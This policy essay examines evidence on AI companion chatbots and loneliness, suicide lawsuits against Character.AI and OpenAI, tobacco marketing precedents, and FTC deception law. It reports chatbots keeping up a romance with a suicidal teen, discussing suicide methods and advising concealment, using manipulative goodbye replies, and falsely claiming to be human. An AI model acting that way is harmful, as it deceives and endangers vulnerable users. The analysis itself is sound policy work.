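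In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least 10 minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a commercial companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but not after three. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed effects as small as those in the larger studies.

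Guingrich and Graziano also checked whether people formed a habit. Four weeks after the trial, 62% of the word-game players who answered said they had kept playing, compared with 22% of the Replika users. Many people evidently find it easy to stop using a companion. However, these participants would not have downloaded Replika on their own, and a few people can still become absorbed in a product that most lose interest in.

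In the newest trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked the assistants with a browser extension. The two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 SD and saw more people in person. Two weeks after the trial, the gap in loneliness had grown to 0.16 SD. Some participants said they asked relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from ChatGPT.

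This apparently strong evidence for displacement concerns assistants, not companions. Productivity was the main use for 84% of participants, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. Participants also knew which group they were in, and more of the one-day group dropped out (26% against 14%). If the result holds up, it complicates the case for singling out companions, because a chatbot may reduce human contact simply by being useful.

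| Trial | People | Length | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 1,381 | 15 minutes | Companion, formal assistant or very limited chatbot | Loneliness down 8.7, down 2.1 and unchanged (100-point scale) |
| De Freitas and colleagues | 676 | 1 week | Daily companion chats or surveys only | Loneliness about 5 points lower after chats |
| UBC | 296 | 2 weeks | Chatbot, human texting partner or journal | Only human texting reduced loneliness |
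| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | 2 weeks | Two weeks or one day without AI assistants | Loneliness 0.10 SD lower after two weeks without |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 155 | 3 weeks | Replika or word games | No significant difference in loneliness |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | 3 weeks | Agreeable or neutral chatbot | Satisfaction with social life 0.20 SD lower with agreeable chatbot |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | Expressive voice or text | Loneliness slightly lower with voice |
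| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks | Warm or cold chatbot | No difference in emotional or social health |

(The Ibrahim and Fang samples include people assigned to other versions, and in the Ibrahim trial to no chatbot.)

### Why heavy users are often lonely

Trials last weeks and mostly recruit people who had not chosen to use an AI companion on their own. Studies of existing users cover longer relationships, but they separate the product's effects less cleanly from the reasons people started using it.

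*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy use at the start had no direct link to wellbeing at the end, but it predicted heavy use later, and people who were still heavy users reported lower wellbeing and less time with others in person. The indirect links between early use and later wellbeing were tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations.

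Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that companions displace human contact. But they measured time with other people only in the second survey, at the same time as chatbot use, so the result could also come from people who lost touch with friends and then turned to Character.AI. In addition, 63% of the sample did not return for the second survey. Those who returned had started with lower wellbeing and used the chatbot less intensively than those who did not, and the researchers' statistical correction can only partly make up for that.

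In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year to study whether chatbot use precedes loneliness or follows it. The results depended on the measure. On a single question about emotional isolation, increased social use of chatbots predicted increased loneliness. On a broader measure of social connection, chatbot use did not predict a decline, but people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science, for its article *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, that lonely people's interest in AI is intuitive, but that it is surprising that using AI might make people lonelier. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

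A companion could help its users and still look harmful in a survey. Suppose a man's loneliness score rises from 40 to 60 when his marriage ends, then falls to 54 because he talks to a companion every night. A survey that compares him with a contented neighbour who scores 40 and never uses AI will find him 14 points lonelier, even though the companion has made him 6 points less lonely. The same survey result could also reflect harm. If he would have recovered by calling his brother, and the companion removed his reason to call, it could relieve his loneliness every evening and still leave him lonelier a year later than he would have been without it.

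Other traits can drive both chatbot use and loneliness. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a study of active users, found no significant direct relationship between session length and loneliness after accounting for factors such as neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and low mood. Problematic use, which a person struggles to control, was as common among "lonely moderate users" as among "fulfilled dependent users", so hours of use are a poor guide to which users are having problems.

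Before-and-after comparisons are also hard to interpret because people may start using companions when they are already struggling. Researchers at Aalto University in Finland compared the Reddit posts of Replika users with those of similar people who did not use it. According to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, the Replika users' posts increasingly concerned relationships but also showed more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. The university calls this one of the first causal, long-term studies of the question. However, the 18 companion users the team interviewed often said they had started during a period of loneliness, grief or breakup. Matching people on their earlier posts cannot fully account for events shortly before they installed the app, such as a breakup, which may explain some of the later distress.

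Vulnerable people may respond differently from the average user, but the evidence conflicts. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower wellbeing among people with small social networks who sought emotional support from companions. Because that finding comes from a survey, it does not establish that companion use caused the lower wellbeing. When Guingrich and Graziano split their trial participants by loneliness, self-esteem, mental health and similar measures, the more vulnerable group reported no greater effect on their social lives, although that group had only 31 people.

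Users' accounts are much more positive than the survey results. Most people interviewed for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of young adults in romantic relationships with AI, thought the relationship had been good for them. One woman credited her companion with keeping her emotionally stable and helping her take her medication. A man who used companions between therapy sessions valued being able to talk without getting advice. People who feel helped are probably more willing to give such interviews, and they cannot know how they would have fared without a companion. Still, these benefits are specific, and average loneliness scores from thousands of people would not reflect them.

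### Teenagers

Much of the legislation concerns minors, but the trials above recruited adults or university students. The closest evidence is the UBC trial of first-semester students, in which the researchers detected no benefit or harm from the chatbot.

In the 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, about a third of teenage users found talking to a companion at least as satisfying as talking to friends, and about a third had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did. But 80% still spent more time with their friends than with companions. Because such surveys only record teenagers' experiences, they cannot show whether a companion changes a teenager's mental health.

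Teenagers may well be more susceptible than adults because they have less experience of relationships to compare a companion with, but this remains an inference. Ethics boards are unlikely to approve a trial that assigns fourteen-year-olds to a clingy chatbot for a month. A trial like Zhao and colleagues', which pays existing users to stop, would be easier to defend and would answer much of the question.

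### When a company changes the character

Some crude evidence comes from companies altering characters that people were attached to. In February 2023 Luka, the company behind Replika, removed erotic role-play from the app, shortly after Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. Users complained that their companions had suddenly become cold. Many described grief, and moderators of the app's Reddit forum posted suicide-prevention resources. In March Luka restored the old behaviour for people who had joined before February.

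OpenAI never sold ChatGPT as a companion, but some users protested that they had lost a friend when it removed the older GPT-4o model at the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days. It retired the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

Both episodes are good evidence of attachment because users had a working chatbot, in OpenAI's case a more capable one, but wanted the previous character back. A controlled trial by Kirk and colleagues also suggests attachment. When it ended, participants could choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% did. People who had used the chatbot for a month were twice as likely to do so as a separate group who had had a single conversation.

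Distress at losing something does not show that having it was harmful. People also grieve when a pet dies or a club closes, usually because they valued it. The users who posted were probably among the most attached, and nobody had measured their wellbeing beforehand. The harm these episodes do show came from the withdrawal, which was the company's decision or, in Replika's case, partly a regulator's.

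Anyone who orders a company to change a persona should consider how the company will introduce the change to existing users. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026), a paper on how users respond to such disruptions, suggests that the effects depend on the kind of change and how the company designs it. It may be best to avoid having users say goodbye to a cold persona. In the British trial, 15.8% of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other four versions.

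### Deaths and lawsuits

The cases that have most influenced lawmakers involve suicides. Public discussion of these cases tends to mix together what the family alleges, what the chat logs contain and what a court or settlement has resolved.

Sewell Setzer III, the fourteen-year-old in the Florida case, died in February 2024. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind Character.AI, its founders and Google in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. She alleged that the company had knowingly designed an addictive and sexualised product, which had caused her son to withdraw from his life and had caused his death. The messages quoted in her complaint show a romantic relationship between Sewell and the character, and several conversations about suicide. At one point the character told him not to talk that way. In the last exchange, he wrote that he could "come home" to the character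 right away, and it urged him to do it.

The logs show that a product open to teenagers kept up a romance with a suicidal boy. They can't show what he would have done without it, and the last exchange never mentions death, so the model may have continued a love story without detecting any danger. That would be a serious safety failure, but a different one from encouraging suicide. In May 2025 a judge let most of the claims proceed and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, but a judge making such a ruling assumes that the allegations are true. The parties settled in January 2026, before any trial, and did not announce the terms, so no court decided what caused the death. A company may settle because it expects to lose or because it does not want a jury to read the transcripts.

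*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns ChatGPT, a general assistant. Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old Californian, began using it for schoolwork in 2024 and died in April 2025. His parents sued in August, alleging that OpenAI had rushed out GPT-4o with features that foster dependence, and that the chatbot had isolated their son and helped him plan his death. According to their complaint, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nobody intervened.

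In the logs the family released, ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him. When he wrote that he wanted his family to notice a sign of what he intended, it advised him to keep the sign hidden. It also repeatedly suggested that he seek help. OpenAI confirmed to reporters that the quoted messages were accurate but said they lacked context. In its formal answer in November 2025, the company denied causing the death. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had bypassed the safeguards in breach of OpenAI's terms, and that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT.

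Much of the dispute is therefore about causation and responsibility rather than what the chatbot wrote. Transcripts like these are strong evidence that warning signs were present and that safeguards failed in long conversations, but weak evidence of how often chatbots contribute to deaths. Chatbots have so many users that some people who die by suicide will have confided in one even if it made no difference, and nobody publishes transcripts from users whom a companion talked out of suicide.

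### Four claims about harm

**Persuasive tactics change what users do, though the changes are modest.** The evidence is strong because it comes from two randomised experiments, the farewell study and the trial by Kirk and colleagues. In the Kirk trial, a warmer manner made people more attached and more interested in future AI companionship.

**The tactics make users lose time or money.** The evidence that users lose time is moderate. Live tests at Meta and Chai indicate that training for engagement makes people use a chatbot more, but the extra time is a loss only if users would rather have spent it elsewhere, which the tests did not measure. The evidence that users lose money is weak. Auditors have documented hidden prices and paywalls placed at emotional moments, but none of the experiments here measured whether these made people spend more. The companies could probably answer this from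 their own sales records.

There is moderately good evidence that companions cause emotional dependence in the sense of sadness at parting and a wish for more, both of which rose in a large randomised trial. The evidence is weak that they cause dependence that crowds out the rest of someone's life. Replika was less habit-forming than word games, and people given an agreeable chatbot saw their friends as much as before. Guingrich and Graziano also summarise a five-week study in which people who used general chatbots for emotional conversations became more attached to them but not more dependent. The best evidence of displaced human contact comes from people who used ChatGPT mainly for work. Long-term companion users may well differ, but the studies of them cannot separate cause from effect.

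There is little evidence that AI companions cause serious psychological or physical harm to the typical adult user, and the British trial is good evidence against any large average effect within a month. It is plausible that they seriously harm a few vulnerable people, because the transcripts show chatbots responding dangerously to users in crisis, but nobody knows how many people this affects. Current trials are too small to find out. If 2,000 people complete a trial and none comes to serious harm, the true risk could still be as high as about 1 in 670. A harm that affected one user in 10,000 would probably go undetected in every study described here, but in an app with 25 million users it would affect 2,500 people.

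## Tobacco marketing limits and what they rested on

People often cite tobacco as a precedent when a company promotes something they think is addictive. The tobacco dispute closest to AI companions concerned Joe Camel, a cartoon camel that R.J. Reynolds used in its American cigarette advertising from 1987 to 1997. Both sides knew that cigarettes were dangerous, but they disagreed about whether an appealing character had made children smoke.

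### Joe Camel

In December 1991 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published several studies of the Joe Camel campaign. In the best known, *Brand Logo Recognition by Children Aged 3 to 6 Years* (Fischer, Schwartz and colleagues, 1991), 229 children at ten preschools in Georgia tried to match 22 logos with pictures of 12 products. About 30% of the three-year-olds and 91% of the six-year-olds matched the camel's face with a cigarette. The six-year-olds recognized Joe Camel about as well as they did the Disney Channel's Mickey Mouse logo.

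The figure for six-year-olds comes from 23 children, and the sample was not random. Across all ages, 51% of the children recognised Joe and 54% recognised the Chevrolet logo. The study measured only recognition, which does not show that a child likes a product, let alone that the child will use it. Fischer and colleagues accepted that they could not predict whether the children would smoke. They found that children from smoking households recognised cigarette logos no better than the others, which suggests that the children had learned the logos from advertising rather than from packets at home.

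Another of the 1991 studies concluded that the advertisements were "far more successful at marketing Camel cigarettes to children than to adults" (quoted in Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, *Camel History*). But a brand can gain young customers by taking them from other brands, and even the survey evidence on brand choice was mixed. *Epidemiology of menthol cigarette use in the United States* describes one analysis that found Camel became more popular among adolescent smokers between 1989 and 1993, and another that found little change in its share between 1989 and 1996. The industry also had grounds to question the researchers' neutrality, because anti-smoking groups had funded several of the studies (Education Week, 1992).

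The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigated the campaign and decided in 1994 not to act. The three commissioners in the majority said the question was whether the campaign had increased smoking among children. They wrote that it might seem intuitive that it had, but "the evidence to support that intuition is not there".

Three years later the FTC reversed itself by three votes to two, after 66 members of the House had asked it to look again. It had also received new company records, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *FTC votes to send Joe Camel packing* (1997). The FTC (1997) charged Reynolds with unfairness, which requires substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. It alleged that some Reynolds employees had seen a need for younger smokers by 1984, and that the campaign had led many children to start smoking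 or keep smoking. The agency wanted Reynolds to pay for public education, hand over data on how many of its customers were under 18, and stop using Joe Camel to advertise to children.

Commissioner Azcuenaga dissented, writing in *Statement of Commissioner Mary L. Azcuenaga in R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co* that the new material did not strengthen the case the FTC had rejected in 1994. The other dissenter, Roscoe Starek, added that the agency should wait because settlement talks between the states and the industry might produce the same restrictions anyway.

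Starek's prediction came true. Reynolds dropped the campaign in 1997. The trial opened on 9 November 1998, according to the FTC (1999), and two weeks later Reynolds signed a settlement with 46 states that banned cartoons from cigarette advertising. The FTC then dismissed its case without a ruling on the merits.

Reynolds had asked the judge to find that the FTC had failed to prove causation. The judge did not decide the point, but he doubted that proof required a definitive, statistically significant study. In the FTC's *Order Dismissing Complaint* (1999), the commissioners agreed that other kinds of evidence might be enough, but declined to say what the law required. Joe Camel is a weak legal precedent for action against an appealing character, because the FTC dismissed its only such case and nobody knows whether it would have won.

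Researchers still disagree about how the Joe Camel campaign affected smoking. Calfee (2000), in *The Historical Significance of Joe Camel*, concluded that it had little or no effect beyond shifting young smokers between brands. Newspapers had blamed the campaign for a 50% rise between 1988 and 1996 in the rate at which teenagers became daily smokers. Reason's *Joe Blow* (1999) mocked that inference, with some justification, because the timing alone cannot separate the campaign's effect from that of other changes in those years.

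The evidence on tobacco advertising in general later became much stronger. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *TAPS Causes Tobacco Use* (2026) cites a 2011 review of 19 studies that followed more than 29,000 young people and found that advertising made them more likely to start smoking. In 2012 the US Surgeon General called the relationship causal. The FTC's intuition about cigarette advertising was probably right, but the best evidence came more than a decade after its case ended.

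### The cartoon ban

The *Master Settlement Agreement* of November 1998 ended lawsuits that the states had brought under consumer protection, antitrust and other laws. The tobacco companies denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay hundreds of billions of dollars over time. They also agreed not to target anyone under 18 and to give up billboards, branded merchandise and most sponsorship.

Because these limits were terms of a contract, the states did not have to prove that any of them would reduce smoking. The evidence for the cartoon ban was the same disputed evidence that the FTC had taken to trial. The states got the ban because the companies wanted to end very expensive litigation. AI companion companies face some lawsuits from families, but nothing nearly as large as a claim for the medical bills of 46 states, so regulators are unlikely to get similar terms by bargaining.

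The agreement defines a cartoon as a depiction with comically exaggerated features, human characteristics given to an animal or object, or unnatural abilities such as X-ray vision. The definition includes Joe Camel but exempts drawings already in companies' logos or packaging in July 1998. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Summary of the Master Settlement Agreement (MSA)* points out that companies could also still use human figures such as the Marlboro cowboy.

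If this definition applied to advertisements for AI companions, it would cover the alien that Tolan markets to teenagers and the animated animal in Grok, but probably not a photorealistic girlfriend. Cartoonishness was a rough proxy for appeal to children in cigarette advertising, where a talking animal had no other obvious purpose, but it is a poor proxy for what makes a companion risky. If a legislature applied the definition to the product itself, the clause on human characteristics would cover nearly every companion on the market.

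### "Light" cigarettes and warnings

Cigarette companies used words such as "light" and "mild" for brands that produced less tar and nicotine when a machine smoked them. Unlike the machine, people can take deeper puffs, smoke more cigarettes or cover the ventilation holes with their fingers. In October 1996 the National Cancer Institute published an expert report on the problems with the machine ratings, and the FTC (1997) said it was considering changes to the test. By 2001 the institute had found no convincing evidence that decades of changes in cigarette design had reduced disease.

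Congress banned "light", "mild", "low" and similar descriptors in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009, unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the claim. The evidence for this restriction was better than the evidence against Joe Camel. The case was also easier to make, because Congress only needed grounds to think that the words misled smokers about risk, not an estimate of how many people they had persuaded to smoke.

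The FTC had used similar reasoning against Reynolds' advertisements for Winston cigarettes with "no additives". According to the FTC (1999), the advertisements implied without a reasonable basis that Winstons were less hazardous than other cigarettes. Reynolds agreed to print "No additives in our tobacco does NOT mean a safer cigarette" (quoted in Arent Fox's *FTC Review*, 1999). Companies can get around a ban on particular words, though. When the 2009 ban took effect, Marlboro Lights became Marlboro Gold, and smokers could still tell which packet was supposed to be lighter.

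Warnings came much earlier. Congress required one on cigarette packets from 1966, after the Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The evidence of harm was strong, but there was little evidence that a printed sentence would change anyone's behaviour. In the 1991 preschool study, only 10% of the children matched the health warning with a cigarette, barely more than the 8% expected from guessing. That is unsurprising in children who cannot read, but it illustrates how much less recognisable a line of text is than a character. Later research supported large pictures, and the 2009 Act required them on American packets, but lawsuits then delayed them for more than a decade.

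### Wider limits on promotion

The 2009 Act also gave the FDA authority over tobacco products. FDA rules under the Act turned several promises from the 1998 settlement into binding law, including limits on free samples, brand sponsorship and branded merchandise. Congress could draw on a 2008 National Cancer Institute review. Tobacco in Australia's *The merits of banning tobacco advertising* lists the review's main arguments for a comprehensive ban, including that young people could not avoid the advertising and that partial bans did not work. Congress still passed a partial ban, in part because American courts protect truthful tobacco advertising as speech.

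The World Health Organization's tobacco convention, adopted in 2003, goes further by requiring countries that join it to ban all tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship, as far as their constitutions allow. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it. By 2003 nobody seriously disputed the harm from smoking, but the evidence that advertising bans reduce smoking came mostly from comparisons between countries, which economists were still arguing about.

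### Whether advertising bans work

The most influential comparison, Saffer and Chaloupka's *Tobacco Advertising* (1999), estimated that a comprehensive set of bans reduces tobacco consumption by 6.3%, while a limited set has little or no effect. *The Effect of Advertising on Tobacco and Alcohol Consumption* explains why. A company barred from advertising in one medium moves its money to the next best one. It gets somewhat less for each dollar and may spend more to compensate. Consumption falls only when the company runs out of good alternatives.

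Saffer and Chaloupka predicted that the American settlement's ban on outdoor advertising would have little effect on total marketing or smoking. The FTC (2001) reported that the five largest manufacturers spent $8.24 billion on marketing in 1999, the first year under the settlement, 22.3% more than in 1998. The Interagency Committee on Smoking and Health, a US government advisory body, cites work by Chaloupka indicating that money previously spent on billboards went into promotion in shops.

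Cigarette sales fell in 1999, and smoking among American teenagers has fallen a great deal since. The settlement probably contributed, but manufacturers also raised prices to pay for it, and *Dramatic Reductions in Cigarette Smoking Prevalence among High School Youth* notes that the settlement coincided with other new policies and funded large campaigns against youth smoking. Nobody can say how much of the decline came from removing cartoons and billboards.

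According to the FTC's *Cigarette Report for 2022* (2023), the major manufacturers spent $8.01 billion on marketing in 2022, or about 92 cents for every packet of 20 they sold.

| Type of marketing, 2022 | Spending ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Price discounts through retailers | 5,740 |
| Price discounts through wholesalers | 1,140 |
| Other payments to wholesalers and retailers | 825 |
| Coupons | 89.5 |
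| Advertisements inside shops | 37.3 |
| Magazine advertisements | 4.9 |
| Outdoor advertisements | 3.1 |

Discounts made up 86% of the total. The restrictions had almost eliminated advertising that gives a cigarette a personality, but discounts still gave the companies an effective way to sell cigarettes. Something similar happened when British gambling companies stopped advertising on television during live football. *How did the 'whistle-to-whistle' ban affect gambling advertising on TV?* found fewer advertisements in the restricted period and some increases outside it.

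Critics dispute the finding that comprehensive advertising bans reduce smoking. Nelson's *Cigarette Demand, Structural Change, and Advertising Bans* used data from 20 countries for 1970 to 1995 and identified three statistical faults in earlier studies. The most serious for a policymaker is that the studies treated bans as if governments adopted them at random. A country where smoking is already unpopular can pass a ban more easily, so smoking may fall after the ban but not because of it. Cigarette demand also changed in the mid-1980s for reasons other than bans, and studies that ignored long-running trends in consumption could find relationships that did not exist.

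A review by Lancaster and Lancaster in 2003 went further and concluded that even full bans probably have little or no effect. *Comment on 'The economics of tobacco advertising'*, by Franke and Andrews, disputes that review, which counted how many published estimates were statistically significant. About 71% of 199 estimates did not show a significant reduction, but the 29% that did is well above the 2% or 3% expected by chance if bans never worked. Many of the estimates came from overlapping data, so this doesn't prove that bans work either. Counting significant results is a bad way to detect a modest effect, particularly when the count mixes partial bans with full ones.

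Newer evidence is more favourable to bans. Saad, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship bans on smoking prevalence*, pooled 16 studies with about half a million participants. Bans were associated with 20% lower odds of smoking and a 37% lower risk of starting, as Chadwick (2025) reported. If a quarter of a population smokes, 20% lower odds would reduce the share to about 21%. Nelson's objection still partly applies to the pooled studies, because governments that ban advertising often also raise taxes and restrict smoking in public places. It still seems most likely that comprehensive bans have a moderate effect and partial bans a much smaller one.

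### How far a companion resembles a cigarette

The case against Joe Camel was that the character made children smoke and that smoking harmed them. The harm was beyond dispute, but the FTC struggled to show that the character made children smoke.

Compared with the evidence on Joe Camel, the evidence on AI companions is stronger on whether a persona can change behaviour but weaker on whether that change does serious harm. In randomised experiments, a manipulative reply to a goodbye kept people in the conversation longer, and a warmer manner made them more attached. Research has not shown that the extra use does serious harm, and the largest trial found no average effect on wellbeing after a month. A regulator who applies the tobacco argument to companions is therefore assuming a level of harm that research has not established.

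Another difficulty is that time spent with a companion is not reliably related to harm. The risk from smoking rises with the number of cigarettes and the years of smoking, so a measure that reduces consumption almost certainly reduces disease. But a person may use an hour with a companion to rehearse a difficult call to his mother or to avoid making it. More intense personas also do not always have stronger effects. In the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, so a ban on only the most effusive characters would have missed the version to which people became most attached.

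Cigarettes give smokers pleasure, but much of the relief they provide is relief from nicotine withdrawal. Companions may similarly come to soothe a need they created in some long-term users, who are sad when a conversation ends and want another. But in the Harvard experiments, a first 15-minute conversation made people less lonely, and they could hardly have been in withdrawal from a companion they had just met. A rule against warm personas would take away much of that relief from loneliness, whereas smokers lost no comparable relief when the Joe Camel ads ended.

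The law on minors also differs between cigarettes and AI companions. Selling cigarettes to anyone under 18 was already illegal when the FTC brought its case, so Reynolds had no legitimate interest in attracting children. A companion company can argue that teenagers are legitimate customers wherever the law lets them use its app. Before a legislature limits marketing that appeals to minors, it has to decide which companions minors should not be allowed to use.

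### Which tools carry over

A comprehensive advertising ban like those on tobacco would not suit AI companions. Such a ban makes sense for a product that no one should take up, and the evidence on companions does not support that judgement for adults. It would also work badly, because companies that could no longer advertise on social media would have more reason to promote the product through notifications and the character's own messages, which are much harder for outsiders to see.

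Health warnings modelled on those for tobacco would be premature, because smoking is known to cause lung cancer, while the claim that AI companions cause loneliness is still a hypothesis with evidence on both sides. This objection doesn't apply to telling users that they are talking to software, which is true whether or not companions cause harm.

Limits on marketing that appeals to minors can survive if lawmakers attach them to particular products, such as companions that offer sexual or romantic role-play. The case for such limits is strongest where the company itself says its product is for adults. The limits should depend on where an advertisement runs, whom it depicts and what it promises, since a ban on cartoons would miss too much.

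Lawmakers could also base penalties on who uses the product. *Brand Differences in Underage Tobacco Use as Evidence for Targeted Sanctions* found that people under 21 smoked 0.8% of all cigarettes in the United States in 2020 and 2021, but 3.7% of Camel menthols, and argues for penalties tied to such differences. Under a similar rule, an adult companion app with an unusually large share of teenage users would pay a penalty whatever its characters looked like, and regulators would not have to guess which characters appeal to children. But they would need reliable data on users' ages, which companies often lack and cannot collect without some loss of privacy.

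**Limits on misleading descriptors** carry over with the least adjustment, because they do not depend on proof that companions are harmful. The equivalent of "light" would be a word such as "therapeutic", or a promise to cure loneliness. A regulator can ask what evidence the company has, as the FTC did with Winston. The trials so far would support a claim that talking to a companion makes some people feel less lonely for a while, but not a claim of lasting relief. The rule would have to cover the overall impression as well as specific words, or companies will imply the same claims in other ways, as Philip Morris did when it renamed Marlboro Lights as Marlboro Gold.

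**Disclosure of internal research** matters more for companions than it did for cigarettes, because much less is known about them. The 1998 settlement prohibited agreements to suppress research and opened company files to the public, many millions of documents according to Truth Initiative's *Master Settlement Agreement*. Company files and court testimony later showed that British American Tobacco had ghost-written reports from the 1980s concluding that advertising bans did not reduce smoking. An advertising trade association had published the reports under its own name, and opponents of restrictions had cited them for years.

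Tobacco researchers got those files decades late. Regulators could ask companion companies now for their tests of how the app should reply when a user says goodbye, data on spending by their heaviest users, and records of how many people delete the app and come back. Requiring companies to publish the research they have already done could backfire, because a company may decide not to run a study if it expects to have to publish an embarrassing result. It would be safer to require every large companion company to make a few specified measurements.

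## Deception law: false personas and hidden advertising

In the Joe Camel case, the FTC had to show that a character had caused children substantial injury. The FTC has less to prove when it accuses a company of deception, which in US law means misleading people about something that matters to their choice. That makes deception a promising basis for action on AI companions, where false statements are easy to find but there is little evidence of serious harm.

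### What the FTC has to prove

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive practices but does not define them. The FTC still uses the three-part test it set out in a letter to Congress (FTC, 1983). A claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead, if the consumers it would mislead are acting reasonably in the circumstances, and if it is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do.

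The FTC does not have to prove that a deceptive claim injured anyone or find a customer who believed it. James Miller, its chairman in the early 1980s, wanted Congress to require proof of injury, but the agency's oversight committee rebuked him, according to BBB National Programs' *Politics Aside, Advertising Gains Guidance on Deception and Substantiation in the 1980s*. The 1983 letter treats injury and materiality as "different names for the same concept". If people would have chosen differently had they known the truth, the FTC assumes that the deception probably harmed them.

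The FTC presumes a claim is material if the company made it expressly, or if it concerns health, safety, cost or the product's central characteristics. For other claims, it may need evidence of materiality, such as a consumer survey or the fact that people pay more for a product with the advertised feature.

Most of the difficulty in applying deception law to AI companions is in deciding who counts as a "reasonable consumer". A company is not liable just because a few people misunderstand its claim, for example by thinking that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But if it aims a claim at a particular group, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would understand it. The FTC's example is a cure advertised to the terminally ill. It would probably apply the same test to a company that advertises a companion to lonely people as a friend.

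The FTC doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone, so it matters less whether a designer wrote a false statement or the model generated it. A company might still argue that a statement its model generated is not the company's own claim. A Canadian tribunal rejected a similar argument from Air Canada in 2024, after the airline's website chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. It is uncertain whether American courts would agree.

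### Claims to be human

In *The Ticker Tape*, Phillips quotes chatbots on several companion services that were asked in November 2026 whether they were human. Pi replied that it was an AI. One character on Nastia claimed to be "fully flesh and blood", while another said it was "not quite human". An Oscar Wilde character on Character.AI claimed to be "quite human, I assure you".

No reasonable person would believe the Oscar Wilde character's claim to be real, and Character.AI displays a notice that its characters are not real people. The first Nastia character is more of a problem because it gave a specific false answer about the product's central characteristic. The company could reply that anybody who downloads an AI companion app knows what it is. However, according to the FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2015), a disclosure generally has to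 appear at the same time as the claim it corrects, so a notice at sign-up may not cure a false claim made six months later. The FTC would probably have a good case if a user stepped out of the story to ask a sincere question, but a poor one if the user had chosen to role-play with a human character.

The reasonable-consumer test can leave the people most at risk unprotected. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a 76-year-old New Jersey man, whose mind had declined after a stroke, died after falling while hurrying to meet Meta's chatbot "Big sis Billie". The chatbot had repeatedly assured him that she was real and had given him an address. The chat carried an AI label, and Meta could argue that this was enough for an ordinary user and that it had not aimed the character at people with cognitive impairments. Some states now require companions to disclose that they are software, which avoids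 arguments about what a reasonable person would have believed.

### Claims to have feelings

A companion's statement "I love you" is harder to challenge. To prove it false, the FTC would have to establish what the model feels, if anything. The FTC could instead argue that the company has no reasonable basis for the claim, but the company would answer that users understand the affection as a performance, as many do. A survey of the app's users could show how many take the statement literally, and the FTC accepts that kind of evidence.

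Statements about events would be easier to challenge than statements about feelings. Examples include the entries in Replika's diary of the character's day and a companion's claim that it has been waiting for hours for a message. A language model does not wait between messages, so the claim about waiting is false whatever one thinks about machine feelings. A survey would still have to test whether it misleads anyone.

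Advertising slogans such as Replika's "The AI companion who cares" are hard to classify. The FTC generally ignores puffery, meaning exaggeration that ordinary buyers don't take seriously. But it once refused to excuse the phrase "electronic miracle" in advertising for a television antenna, because the phrase reinforced the seller's other exaggerated claims. "Cares" could similarly reinforce a promise of better mental health.

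Deception law also does little for users who respond to a companion's expressions of feeling without believing the feelings are real. Figueroa (2026), in *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, quotes the legal scholar Daniel Solove: "AI can also be manipulative even if we know it is a simulation." A companion that begs a user to stay may persuade someone who has no false beliefs about it.

### Claims to be a therapist or to relieve loneliness

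The FTC would have a much better case against a companion that claims to be a therapist. The claim concerns health, so the FTC would presume it is material. Disclosing that the therapist is software would not help the app much, because a user could reasonably believe that an AI therapist had been clinically tested or was supervised by professionals.

The FTC's case against DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer", is a close precedent. Customers knew they were dealing with a robot, but the FTC alleged that the company had never tested its claim that the robot performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and stop making such claims without evidence. The order became final in early 2025.

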